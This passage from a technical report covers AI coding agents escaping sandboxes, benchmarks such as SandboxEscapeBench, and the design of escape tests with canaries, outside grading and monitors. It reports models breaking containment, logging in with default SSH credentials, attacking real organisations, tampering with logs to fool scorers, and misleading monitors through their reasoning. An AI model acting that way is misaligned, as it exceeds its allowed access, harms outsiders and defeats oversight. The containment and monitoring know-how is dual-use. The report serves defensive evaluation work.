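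In the example, the developer should disconnect the laptop from the VM, then block the VM's network from the cloud provider's control panel. If the laptop may also be compromised, using another device to block the network is safer. Saving a copy of the VM's disk before deleting it preserves evidence, but nobody should open that copy on the laptop.

What to revoke depends on what the VM could use:

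| Access the VM had | What to revoke or replace | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| The coding agent's Git identity | Its token and any SSH keys | Pushes, new access keys and automatic jobs |
| The editor's Git helper | The developer's GitHub login and related tokens | All repositories that login could reach |
| A forwarded key agent | Any logins made through it that are still open | New keys or accounts on every server that accepts the laptop's keys |
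| Secrets in files or environment variables | Every such secret, at the service that issued it | Activity since the VM first held it |
| A credential broker | The VM's session credential | The broker's request log; replace the real secret if the broker had a flaw |
| The model service | The credential sent to the VM | Unexpected use and charges |
| A route that may have run code on the laptop | All credentials available on the laptop | Returned files and other machines the laptop could reach |

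A forwarded SSH key may not need replacing if the laptop is safe, because the VM normally couldn't copy it. But an attacker could have used it to log in to the production server and add another key there, which would still work after the original was replaced.

If hostile code may have run on the laptop, the developer should reinstall its operating system from a trusted source and create new credentials on a clean device, because changing passwords on the affected laptop could give the attacker the new ones. The developer should also compare the live site with the last version known to be safe, since a harmful change may remain after every stolen token has stopped working.

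## What do existing sandbox-escape tests measure?

The most detailed public test of sandbox escape by AI models, SandboxEscapeBench, covers only one of these protections, the isolation that a container provides. Researchers at AISI and the University of Oxford built it, and AISI announced it on 23 March 2026. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) describe the design and first results in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*. They later added scores for newer models.

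### A container inside a virtual machine

The model works in a container with a deliberate weakness. The container runs inside a VM with no known weakness, so a model that gets out of the container is still confined. This second, stronger boundary is the test's outer containment. A run goes as follows:

1. The test software starts the VM, puts a line of secret text in a file on its disk, and starts the container.
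2. A prompt tells the model that it is helping an ethical security company, that it is inside a container, and that it should escape and read the file. The prompt does not reveal the weakness.
3. The model runs commands in the container, usually with administrator rights there. It has an internet connection but no search tool.
4. The model submits the text. The run counts as a success only if the text matches exactly.

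Most unsuccessful runs end when the model uses up its budget of tokens, the small chunks of text it reads and writes (not login tokens).

The 18 tasks cover three layers of container software. Four involve orchestration, meaning Kubernetes and the permissions it grants. Eight involve the runtime (the software that starts containers) and its settings. In one of these eight, the container can reach Docker's background service, as in one of Pillar Security's findings. The other six involve the kernel that the container shares with the VM.

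A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need to complete it, from under ten minutes to one or two hours. Two other experts rated the tasks independently, and no two ratings of a task differed by more than two levels. Every task has a reference solution, which shows that it can be solved.

### From about half the runs to every task

Each model was supposed to get five attempts at each task, or 90 runs. Nearly all the larger models escaped every time at levels 1 and 2, where most tasks involve configuration mistakes. The table gives success rates for the harder levels and for the whole benchmark, with 95% intervals (the range of underlying success rates consistent with the runs). The last column is a count based on the results for individual tasks.

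| Model | Token budget per run | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All levels | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% (19–37%) | 6 of 18 |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% (39–60%) | 9 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% (42–63%) | 10 of 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% (54–74%) | 15 of 18 |
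| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% (55–75%) | 14 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% (57–77%) | 14 of 18 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% (76–91%) | 18 of 18 |

With only five attempts per task, results for single tasks are imprecise. If a model succeeds on all five, the confidence interval for its success rate is 57% to 100%.

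Marchand and colleagues give more than one overall figure for Opus 4.5. The results for each task suggest that it escaped in 44 runs, which is 49% of the 90 planned runs and 52% of the 84 that received a score. The paper also says it escaped in 56% of runs, but that figure matches the share of tasks it solved at least once (10 of 18). The paper compares this 56% with 100% for Mythos Preview, which is explicitly the share of tasks solved at least once. Measured by runs, the increase is from 52% to 84%. The comparison by task matters more if an attacker can keep trying, and the comparison by run matters more if the attacker gets a single attempt.

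The best score on SandboxEscapeBench went from about half the tasks to all of them in under five months, between Anthropic's release of Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and its announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Marchand and colleagues note that scores on Cybench, another hacking benchmark, took about 18 months to rise from roughly 10% to 82%. However, some of the increase on SandboxEscapeBench may have come from letting the newer models use 40 times as many tokens.

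The difficulty ratings are also only a rough guide to what models find hard. Mythos Preview did much better at level 5 than at level 4, although level 4 has only two tasks and the interval for that level runs from 11% to 60%.

All 18 weaknesses are publicly documented and have known exploits, so a model may have learned useful details about them in training. This helps explain why Mythos Preview solved every task here but found no new way out of an up-to-date, properly configured sandbox. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* mentions a private set of tasks for the institute's own use but gives no scores for it.

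### Larger budgets and broken sandboxes

In the first round, each doubling of the token budget raised success rates by roughly the same number of percentage points. Many runs cost about a dollar, so repeated attempts are cheap. Marchand and colleagues warn that a model's failure on a small budget does not rule out a weakness.

In another version of the test, a hint told the model what the weakness was. On small budgets, the hint helped both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 considerably. On larger ones, it roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks but barely changed GPT-5's. Finding the weakness was therefore a large part of the difficulty for Opus 4.5.

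With 100 million tokens, success rates on the harder tasks stopped rising, largely because models' exploit attempts crashed their own sandbox's container or VM, leaving them unable to continue. This happened in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, 20 of 31 for Opus 4.6, 19 of 30 for GPT-5.4 Pro, and 15 of 32 for GPT-5.5. Roughly a quarter of the crashes took down the whole VM. Some models then tried to tell the evaluation team what had happened.

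The benchmark counts a crash as a failure, on the grounds that a crash in real use would attract attention and stop the model. That is reasonable for a company with staff watching its servers, but a developer who finds in the morning that a disposable VM has crashed may just start another. Mythos Preview's 84% may also understate its ability, since it failed only when its sandbox was no longer working.

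The score depends on both a model's skill and how readily it follows an instruction to break out, so a low score does not always mean low ability. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-5, but it gave up before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed runs. It also used refusal language at some point in about 46% of all its runs, often asking for proof of authorisation. The Claude models in the first round kept trying until the tokens ran out.

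### Four routes that nobody had planned

While building the benchmark, the researchers found that models had reached the secret file in four ways they had not intended:

- **A default password.** The researchers created the VMs with a program called Vagrant. One model logged in to the VM over SSH by guessing Vagrant's default username and password.
- **A default key.** Another model knew that Vagrant's standard private SSH key is public, downloaded it and logged in. Vagrant normally replaces this key, but a setting had prevented it.
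- **An easier kernel flaw.** In a task about one flaw in an old kernel, a model used a simpler flaw in the same kernel.
- **Dirty COW.** In another kernel task, Opus 4.5 chose this well-known 2016 flaw over the planted one. This is the task behind Opus 4.5's 14% at level 5. Marchand and colleagues write that no model in the first round succeeded at levels 4 or 5, so it is unclear how those two successes came about.

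The researchers turned off password logins, let Vagrant replace its key, disabled the unwanted kernel feature, and removed a container privilege that the Dirty COW route needed. They read the records of successful runs to catch new shortcuts, because the secret text alone does not show how a model obtained it.

The two SSH logins are the benchmark's closest match to a reverse channel. Neither model broke the container's isolation. Each could log in because the VM ran an SSH server, the container could reach it over the network, and the server accepted a credential that the model could get. A remote VM can log in to a developer's laptop under the same three conditions. The benchmark's credentials were public defaults, but a remote VM would need the developer's own key or another login that the laptop accepts.

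The researchers were right to close these routes because they wanted to measure escape from containers, but the published scores therefore leave out the kind of route that matters most to someone using a remote VM. The tests also show that models told to find a flaw in a container will use an ordinary login if one is available.

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) argues that, as a general rule, a test environment must be more secure than the system being tested. Its example is a model that should be analysing source code but finds it easier to leave the container and read the answers. According to Marchand and colleagues, OpenAI reported a real case in 2024, when its o1 model used a misconfigured Docker service to read protected files during a hacking test.

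### What the benchmark leaves out

SandboxEscapeBench measures a model's ability to escape a sandbox. The prompt asks the model to escape and permits whatever the challenge requires, so the scores don't show how likely a model is to try without being asked. The weaknesses are deliberate, nothing monitors the run, and the model has no reason to hide. Marchand and colleagues caution against treating the results as the likelihood that a model would break into a defended system. The benchmark also excludes attacks on the software that runs the VM and attempts to persuade the people in charge.

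The test doesn't include a developer, so nobody connects an editor, forwards an SSH agent, approves a request or fetches the finished work. The only machine the coding agent could escape to is the VM that runs the container.

A high score therefore doesn't show that an agent could reach the laptop. If the coding agent in the running example breaks out of a container on the remote VM, it reaches the rest of the VM, which many developers let it access anyway. It would still need a reverse channel, or a flaw in some other software, to get to the laptop.

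A low score would not be very reassuring either. If the developer has made the key agent available inside the container, a coding agent can use a forwarded key without leaving the container or knowing any kernel flaws. Ordinary SSH programs look for a key agent automatically, so discovery, which was hard for Opus 4.5 in the benchmark, may be trivial here.

The results are more directly useful to someone who runs a coding agent in a container on their own laptop. Marchand and colleagues advise treating plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default, and the high scores on configuration mistakes support this advice.

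### Other tests of sandboxes and coding agents

Rashidi's July 2026 survey lists SandboxEscapeBench alongside two tests with different aims. RedCode tests whether a coding agent will run or write code already known to be risky. It has more than 4,000 cases in Python and Bash. The 19 models tested on it rejected dangerous operating-system actions more often than code with subtle bugs. SandboxEval tests the software used to evaluate AI models. It runs untrusted code in an evaluation framework and checks for leaked data, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access.

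RedCode is closer to everyday coding than an escape game is, but it tests what the coding agent does inside its sandbox. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) takes most of its goals from RedCode and runs them in Docker. It acknowledges that RedCode may not cover all threats to real coding agents, and that a Docker sandbox differs from real deployments in its tools, permissions and outside connections. Those connections include the reverse channels.

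*SandboxBench* is a less well-known test from Inspect Evals, a public collection for AISI's testing software. In eight of its 15 challenges, the model has to break out of a container. In three it has to get data past a network filter, and in four it has to find planted credentials in places such as environment variables and settings files. To pass an escape challenge, the model has to write a file on the host, which is stricter than requiring it to read one.

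Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 11 of the 15 challenges when given hints. It found the credentials in three of the four credential challenges, and in the fourth, the service that should have held them did not exist. It failed to escape from a default container with no planted weakness, which suggests that the other escapes depended on planted weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all passed the same five of the seven escape challenges with planted weaknesses, so the test does little to separate weak models from strong ones.

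The secrets planted in the credential challenges resemble the tokens stored on the example's VM. But a model passes by displaying at least two of them and doesn't have to use them. The challenges include no Git service or production server where it could try.

*agent escape bench* tests each model in several types of sandbox and reports the results as a grid. This could help with the shortage of direct comparisons between protections, which the last section described.

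Another AISI experiment, *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, measured what a coding agent could learn about the people running it. Researchers put OpenClaw in a sandbox with almost no outside network access and told it to find out how and why it was there. It identified AISI and part of AISI's cloud infrastructure, and worked out an employee's full name from a username in the network settings. The researchers hardened the sandbox after each round, but OpenClaw repeatedly found other ways to get the same information. A developer's name could help an attacker choose where to look next, though it does not give access to the developer's laptop.

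### Does any test include the developer's side?

Searches in early December 2026 found no test that puts a model in a remote VM with a live connection to a simulated developer's laptop. The closest is a set of 74 attacks that Commey (2026) built in *Names Are Not Objects* to evaluate a new way of confining coding agents on a Mac.

Eight of the attacks leave a file in the project for a tool outside the sandbox to run later. For some of these, the scoring software imitates the developer after the attack by running a routine Git command in the repository or starting the Python interpreter that the attack replaced. Editor tasks and coding-agent hooks need an open editor, so for those the software only checks that the harmful file is where the tool would read it.

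All eight succeeded against a typical defence, which combines a list of allowed tools with a sandbox for the commands they run. In total, 56 of the 74 attacks got past that defence. Commey also recreated ten publicly disclosed attacks, including GitSpawn and several of Pillar Security's findings, and the defence stopped four of them. This supports Pillar Security's argument that a sandbox can work as designed and still let a harmful file through.

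Commey's own system let none of the eight succeed. It blocked three and held five for human approval. Those five were scored as if nobody would approve them, which is generous given how readily Claude Code users approve prompts. But a reviewer might pay more attention with this system, because it shows which file a request would really change.

The tests use scripted attacks instead of a model. Commey chose this to separate failures of the defence from failures to mislead a model, so the results do not show whether a model would find these routes. The tests also run on one computer, where the project folder is already on the developer's disk. In the running example, the harmful file would first have to get from the VM to the laptop, and fetching a Git branch would not transfer some of these files.

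The table matches the main routes from a remote VM with the closest test of each.

| Route in the example | Closest test | What the test lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking out to the computer that hosts the VM | SandboxEscapeBench | The inner boundary is a container, not a VM |
| Logins stored on the VM | SandboxBench | Any service on which to use them |
| Sending private code to an outside address | SandboxBench | A developer's real network needs, such as GitHub |
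| Forwarded key agent | None found; the accidental SSH logins in SandboxEscapeBench come closest | A key agent and a connected laptop |
| Editor connection | None found | An editor |
| Files brought back to the laptop | Commey's attacks | A model, and a second machine |

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) treats the connection from a sandbox to its host computer as a separate boundary from the sandbox's internet access. But its 23 tests score how convenient sandboxes are, and one of the things they check is whether file changes carry over in both directions. A sandbox can therefore gain a point for a feature that would serve as a reverse channel. Prasakis has good reason to care about convenience, since fewer than 40% of the 68 coding-agent users in an informal survey ran their agents in a sandbox.

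Rashidi describes Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest that introduced a category for coding agents and tested them in conditions closer to a developer's working day. Entrants had to exploit a flaw through a repository, web page or other material they controlled while the agent was doing a common task. They demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that needed the product to run without permission checks, and Domenic runs coding agents on a remote VM without those checks.

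## How should a realistic escape test be designed?

The incidents and benchmarks of 2026 show fairly clearly what a test of escapes to a developer's laptop would need. The question "can it escape?" combines three questions, so the designers first have to choose one. They could test whether a model can reach the laptop when told to (capability), whether it tries to during ordinary work (propensity), or whether a given set of connections and protections would stop a determined attacker.

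| | Capability | Propensity | Strength of a configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Reach a target on the test laptop | Complete an ordinary coding task | Reach the target; no model needed if a script checks known routes |
| What testers vary | The model and its budget | The model and the wording of the task | Settings and software versions |
| What testers hold fixed | The configuration | The configuration and the tasks | The attacker, who controls the whole VM |
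| What counts | Reaching the target | Any attempt, even a failed one | Any route that opens |

A propensity test should count failed attempts, because a clumsy attempt is as much evidence of willingness as a skilful one. When Anthropic recreated part of the Hugging Face incident in simulation, it made the flaws easy to exploit so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. None of its production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks attacked it in 38% of runs.

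In a capability test, an unwilling model can look incapable, as GPT-5.2 may have done in SandboxEscapeBench, so testers need a separate count of runs that end in a refusal or are stopped by the provider's safeguards. In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) told a model to cheat on 180 coding tasks, and its safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. They left those attempts out of their results because a stopped attempt doesn't show how well a grader resists cheating. In a propensity test, by contrast, a model's refusal to cross a boundary belongs in the score.

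Commey's scripted attacks show that testing a configuration may not require a model. If a script gives the same result every time, testers learn more from trying it on other editor versions than from rerunning it on the same one. But a script covers only known routes. To look for others, testers could let a model attack the configuration until it reaches a spending limit. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* suggests treating a test environment as effectively secure if a model told to cheat has not broken it after, say, $10,000 of computing, though it offers this as a higher bar and not a guarantee.

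The wording of the task strongly affects propensity. Anthropic replayed the moment when Claude Opus 4.7 found the real company it went on to attack. With nothing changed, the model acted against the company's site in about 69% of replays. Extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference (67%), but a banner on the site forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. A propensity score therefore applies to a particular prompt and model, not to the model alone. Testers should use at least two prompts, one that a busy developer might type and one that states the limits.

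Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. A claim can turn out to be false, as it did in Anthropic's four incidents, and the model may then doubt whether anything it sees is real.

### A stand-in laptop and developer

The running example needs a remote VM, a stand-in laptop, a Git service and a production server, all built for the test. The stand-in laptop is a virtual machine with a desktop operating system and ordinary settings. It has an editor in its default configuration, a key agent holding a key for the fake production server, a few personal files, and a project folder already marked as trusted in the editor. Its SSH server is off, as on many laptops. A second version could accept logins from the remote VM, as Domenic's machines do. Testers should record the version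 of every program, because an update to any one of them can change the result.

The secrets on these machines are canary credentials, fake secrets that raise an alarm when used. Each should be unique to its location and run, so that an alarm identifies both. Only using a secret should trigger the alarm, because a coding agent that lists its environment variables while debugging will see any token there without intending to use it. Reading a personal file on the laptop is already harmful, so that file can contain a random value that appears nowhere else. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* recommends such hidden values to reveal that a model has reached part of a test it had no reason to see.

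A coding agent can't copy a secret from a forwarded key agent, so the evidence in that case is a login to the fake production server that the simulated developer did not make.

A program on the stand-in laptop plays the developer. It assigns a task, disconnects, reconnects the editor hours later, fetches the finished branch, opens it in the trusted folder and runs the tests. The disconnection matters because Huang's Git login came back only when the editor reconnected. A short run with a constant connection would not have revealed this.

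The simulated developer also needs a rule for approval prompts. Real users approve most of them but not all. Testers could run the test once with a developer who approves everything and again with one who refuses everything, and the escape rate for real users probably lies between the two results. The developer's messages should come from real people, with identifying details removed, because Anthropic found that messages written by a language model can reveal that the scenario is simulated.

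Every task in Anthropic's simulated sandbox tests required crossing a boundary, but most ordinary coding work doesn't. A realistic set would consist mainly of tasks the coding agent can complete, plus a few where something the agent needs is missing and the right response is to stop and say so.

Testers should report results for blocked tasks separately from results for other tasks. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5 attempted a crossing in 15% of runs. If a model attempted one in 15% of blocked tasks and never in others, and one task in fifty was blocked, its overall rate would be 0.3%. The one-in-fifty figure is a guess, and Anthropic doesn't know how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions arise in real use.

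### One channel at a time, then the usual combination

With four channels there are 16 possible combinations, but six set-ups are enough to start with.

| Set-up | What is open | Sign of a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | Any alarm, which would indicate a fault in the test |
| Key agent | Agent forwarding | A login that the simulated developer did not make |
| Git login | A stored token that works for several repositories | A request for a repository outside the task |
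| Editor | A desktop editor with default settings | A program or file access on the laptop that the developer did not start |
| Returned files | A branch that the laptop fetches, opens and tests | Returned code that reads a canary file or uses a canary credential |
| Usual combination | All four | Any of the above |

Testing each channel alone shows which connection allowed an escape. Testing them in combination is also necessary because some routes depend on two things at once. For example, a forwarded key gives access to the laptop only if the laptop also accepts SSH logins. If the combination produces escapes that no single channel did, testers can close one channel at a time to find the cause. The editor is the hardest channel to isolate because signing in to GitHub there may also let the VM use the developer's Git login.

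The definition of a crossing has to be stricter for files returned from the sandbox, because the laptop is supposed to run the project's tests, including any the coding agent wrote. A test that opens the developer's personal files would be an escape, but just running the project's tests is not.

The control run can reveal false alarms, such as those from a backup program that reads the canary files, and routes that the testers left open by accident, such as the default SSH logins in SandboxEscapeBench. However, closing a channel can make a task impossible. An agent that has lost its only way to push code has more reason to look for another login, so the control would no longer be a fair comparison. Testers can avoid this by collecting the finished work from outside the VM in every set-up, so that no task depends on any of the four channels.

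A run without alarms is informative only if the alarms work. Marchand and colleagues gave models the reference solutions to confirm that a successful escape would register. In this test, testers could log in to the fake server and open the canary files themselves before the first run to check that both actions trigger an alarm.

### Containing the test

If a run succeeds, the coding agent may control the stand-in laptop, so everything the laptop can reach has to be fake too, and the outer containment has to enclose both the laptop and the VM. UK AISI's 2025 guidance, *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, describes three kinds of isolation: which tools the model has, whether it can escape to the host computer, and what it can contact over the network. A coding agent needs a full set of tools, so containment has to come from host and network isolation. For high-risk tests, the toolkit offers virtual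 machines as the strongest of its three options.

In AISI's setup, the program that manages the model stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in. This is safer, but many products run this program on the remote VM, so a realistic test should too. The VM then needs a connection to the model. In SplitBench, the grading system that Houlamy and colleagues built, a relay outside the sandbox forwards requests to the model's provider and adds the provider's key itself. By default, the relay blocks the provider's other services, such as file storage, which one run could use to leave data for another. Anthropic similarly asks its partners to make the model's API the only outside connection by default and to keep the keys outside the test environment.

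Coding tasks also need software packages, and the escape in the Hugging Face incident went through a shared package service. Each run should therefore have its own copy of the packages and share no login with other runs. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk code and puts two independent layers of network limits around them, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure.

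Testers should also check the boundary before each evaluation, as Anthropic recommends. It advises partners to have the model inspect the sandbox and then try to escape, with people watching closely, no internet access and ideally a second sandbox around the first. Partners should tell the model to stop and report if it succeeds. The check is worthwhile because sandboxes can be misconfigured. Anthropic searched its own recent evaluations and found that models had exploited various configuration mistakes, although none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

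### Grading from outside

A coding agent that controls the stand-in laptop can also change the laptop's logs. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that models in the Hugging Face incident spent days trying to make the scorer accept cheating, including by tampering with logs. OpenAI found that the attempts it observed to alter the record of the models' actions did not affect the logs its graders and monitors saw.

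SplitBench separates three jobs that many benchmarks combine. The coding agent works in one environment, a fresh environment runs its code, and a trusted component outside both holds the expected answers and decides the result. Houlamy and colleagues tried 429 attacks on the grading of their converted tasks. The original graders accepted 230, and SplitBench accepted none.

An escape test could use the same separation. The grader would hold the list of canary values and take its evidence from the software that runs the virtual machines, not from programs inside them. Every run would start with fresh copies of all the machines. SplitBench would not be suitable because it grades files and cannot yet judge the state of a running service. A person would still need to review the separate grader carefully, because in one converted SplitBench task, a comment in the grading code contained the answer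 and the model found it.

### Live alerts and a rule for stopping

The test is meant to detect when the agent touches a canary on the stand-in laptop, so a run can end when that happens. But if the agent tries to cross the outer boundary, every run should stop immediately.

Anthropic built a classifier that blocks such an action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Many copies of a model working in parallel can do a lot in half an hour, so an automatic stop is better for the outer boundary. OpenAI is developing a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers an alert.

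The monitor should judge the model's actions regardless of the reasons the model gives. In the incident where Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

People also need to know in advance who can act on an alert. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) recommends settling who pauses a run, who escalates a problem and who notifies outsiders. Without such a rule, whoever is on call decides, as happened at OpenAI in June, when staff let the evaluation continue.

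### Realism against safety

A model that believes it is in a test may behave differently, and the direction is hard to predict. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) draws on research into malware, which often behaves harmlessly when it detects that someone is analysing it. A model that did this would look safer in a test than it is. Anthropic found the opposite problem in a simulated hacking exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, and in every harmful run its reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way. The 82% may therefore be a poor guide to how the model treats systems it believes are real.

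Aonzo and colleagues recommend varying the software around the model and reporting the worst result. They also propose "shadow executions", which give the model a realistic environment without irreversible effects, much like the stand-in laptop. Testers could separate out the runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test. This is only a partial solution, because models don't always write down what they are considering.

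Internet access makes a test more realistic, but AISI's incident shows that it also puts outsiders at risk. In 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Out-Law News reports that AISI had not told its models what they were prohibited from doing online. AISI noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Some cybersecurity tests may justify that risk, but a test of routes to a laptop does not, because the routes run between machines that the testers own. Saved copies of documentation can replace much of what a coding agent looks up, though a clever model may notice that most of the web is missing.

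There is a similar disagreement about whether to switch off safeguards. Laboratories remove them for capability tests because leaving them on can hide abilities that an attacker might unlock. But developers use products with the safeguards in place, and the software and instructions of a finished product made OpenAI's models far less likely to attack outside systems. A capability test therefore needs the safeguards off and the strictest containment, while a propensity test, which measures what an agent tends to do, should use the product as sold. People outside the large laboratories can also run propensity tests.

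Anthropic's simulations use an automated auditor that adapts the scenario to draw out bad behaviour, which Anthropic says probably gives higher rates than a fixed environment would. This is useful for finding problems before a release, but a fixed set of tasks is better for estimating everyday risk.

Accidentally impossible tasks push the model towards workarounds, and testers who don't know that a task is impossible will misread the result. Anthropic therefore tells partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable. An escape test needs this check for every set-up, since a task may be solvable with the editor connected and impossible without it.

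### What zero escapes can prove

Suppose the coding agent never reaches the laptop in *n* runs. The observed rate is zero, but the underlying rate, *p*, may be higher. The 95% Wilson interval, which Marchand and colleagues also use, contains every value of *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. The standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so with an observed rate of zero the condition is:

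*p* ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Squaring both sides and dividing by *p* gives *p* ≤ 3.84(1 − *p*)/*n*, because 1.96² is about 3.84. Solving for *p* gives the upper end of the interval:

*p* ≤ 3.84/(*n* + 3.84)

The last column of the table shows what that upper limit would mean for a developer who gives the coding agent 100 tasks.

| Runs without an escape | Highest rate in the interval | Chance of at least one escape in 100 tasks at that rate |
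|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 7.1% | 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.3% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 0.38% | 32% |
| 3,840 | 0.1% | 10% |

Five clean runs are therefore almost no evidence of safety, and even after 300, the true escape rate could be high enough to matter to a regular user. The same caution applies to the production models that never attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic gives an interval of about 26% to 52% for the model it trained to cheat, which is about as wide as a test of 50 runs would produce. If the production models had the same number of runs, zero attacks would be compatible with a true rate of up to 7%.

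A test of 300 runs can easily miss rare events. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents, which together involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a 300-run test would have about one chance in 80 of including any such run. The reviewed runs were hacking exercises, so the rate doesn't carry over to ordinary coding.

The formula also assumes the runs are independent, and runs that share a set-up usually aren't. In four of Anthropic's six runs, Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company. It also found accounts there that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had created. In the Hugging Face incident, Greenblatt counts about 1,200 copies of the models in separate sandboxes, and many of OpenAI's copies exchanged messages through the shared package service.

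Runs can be related even when the copies have no contact, because they share a task, a prompt and a configuration. Statisticians often correct for this by estimating how many independent runs the data are worth:

effective runs = *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *m* is the number of runs per task, and *r* measures how similar the results for one task are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). If *r* is 0.5, 300 runs made up of ten attempts at each of 30 tasks are equivalent to about 55 independent runs, and the upper limit rises from 1.3% to 6.6%. If *r* is 1, they are equivalent to 30 independent runs, and the limit is 11%.

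When there are no escapes, testers cannot estimate *r* from the data, so they must assume a value and state it. New tasks are generally a better use of a budget than more attempts at old ones. AISI's 122 runs all used one challenge, so they show little about how often the models would misbehave on another. No correction helps if one wrong setting on the stand-in laptop blocked a route in every run, which is another reason to test the alarms and use several configurations.

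Suppose the coding agent reaches the laptop in three of 300 runs with the editor connected and in none of 300 control runs. If the editor made no difference, all three escapes would still fall in the editor group about one time in eight, so these counts are weak evidence that connecting the editor raises the escape rate. But a single escape with a complete record proves that the route exists, and the rate then matters for judging how urgently to close it.

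Testers should also report the token budget and the length of each run. OpenAI's models were more likely to join the improvised message board when they had more room to reason, so a result from short runs may not apply to a coding agent that works all night.

### What to publish and what to send to vendors

A useful publication gives the question, the prompts, the software versions, the open channels and the budget. It also gives the number of runs for each task and set-up, including refusals, crashes and alarms in the control. It reports the worst result alongside the average, because a model that behaves well on 29 tasks and badly on one may be a poor choice for someone whose work resembles that one.

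Most of the test software can be public as well. Houlamy and colleagues designed SplitBench assuming that a model may know exactly how the grading works. Only its hidden test data and each run's random starting value have to stay secret. An escape test could likewise publish its grader, keep its canary values secret, and change them for every run.

Some tasks should also stay private, as some in SandboxEscapeBench do, because models can learn published tasks in training or look them up. Of the 64 attempts that fooled SplitBench, 12 relied only on public answers. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* suggests combining a stable set of tasks, for comparison over time, with newer tasks that reflect current software.

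If a coding agent finds an unknown route to the laptop, the transcript shows how to use it. Testers should send the transcript to the vendor first, with the versions and settings needed to reproduce the problem. Once there is a fix, they can publish an account that describes the conditions, the effect and the update but leaves out the working method. OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the package service, about the first flaw on 6 July and restarted its tests the next day. On 8 July, the models got out through a different flaw, so reporting one route is not a sufficient reason to resume testing.

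A vendor may also reply that the behaviour is expected, as Microsoft could with the editor connection. Waiting for a fix would then keep developers uninformed indefinitely, so testers should publish the conditions under which the behaviour occurs and any setting that protects the laptop. If testers withhold the method, outsiders have to take the result on trust, but an independent evaluator with access to the full transcripts could check it, as METR is doing for Anthropic's incidents.
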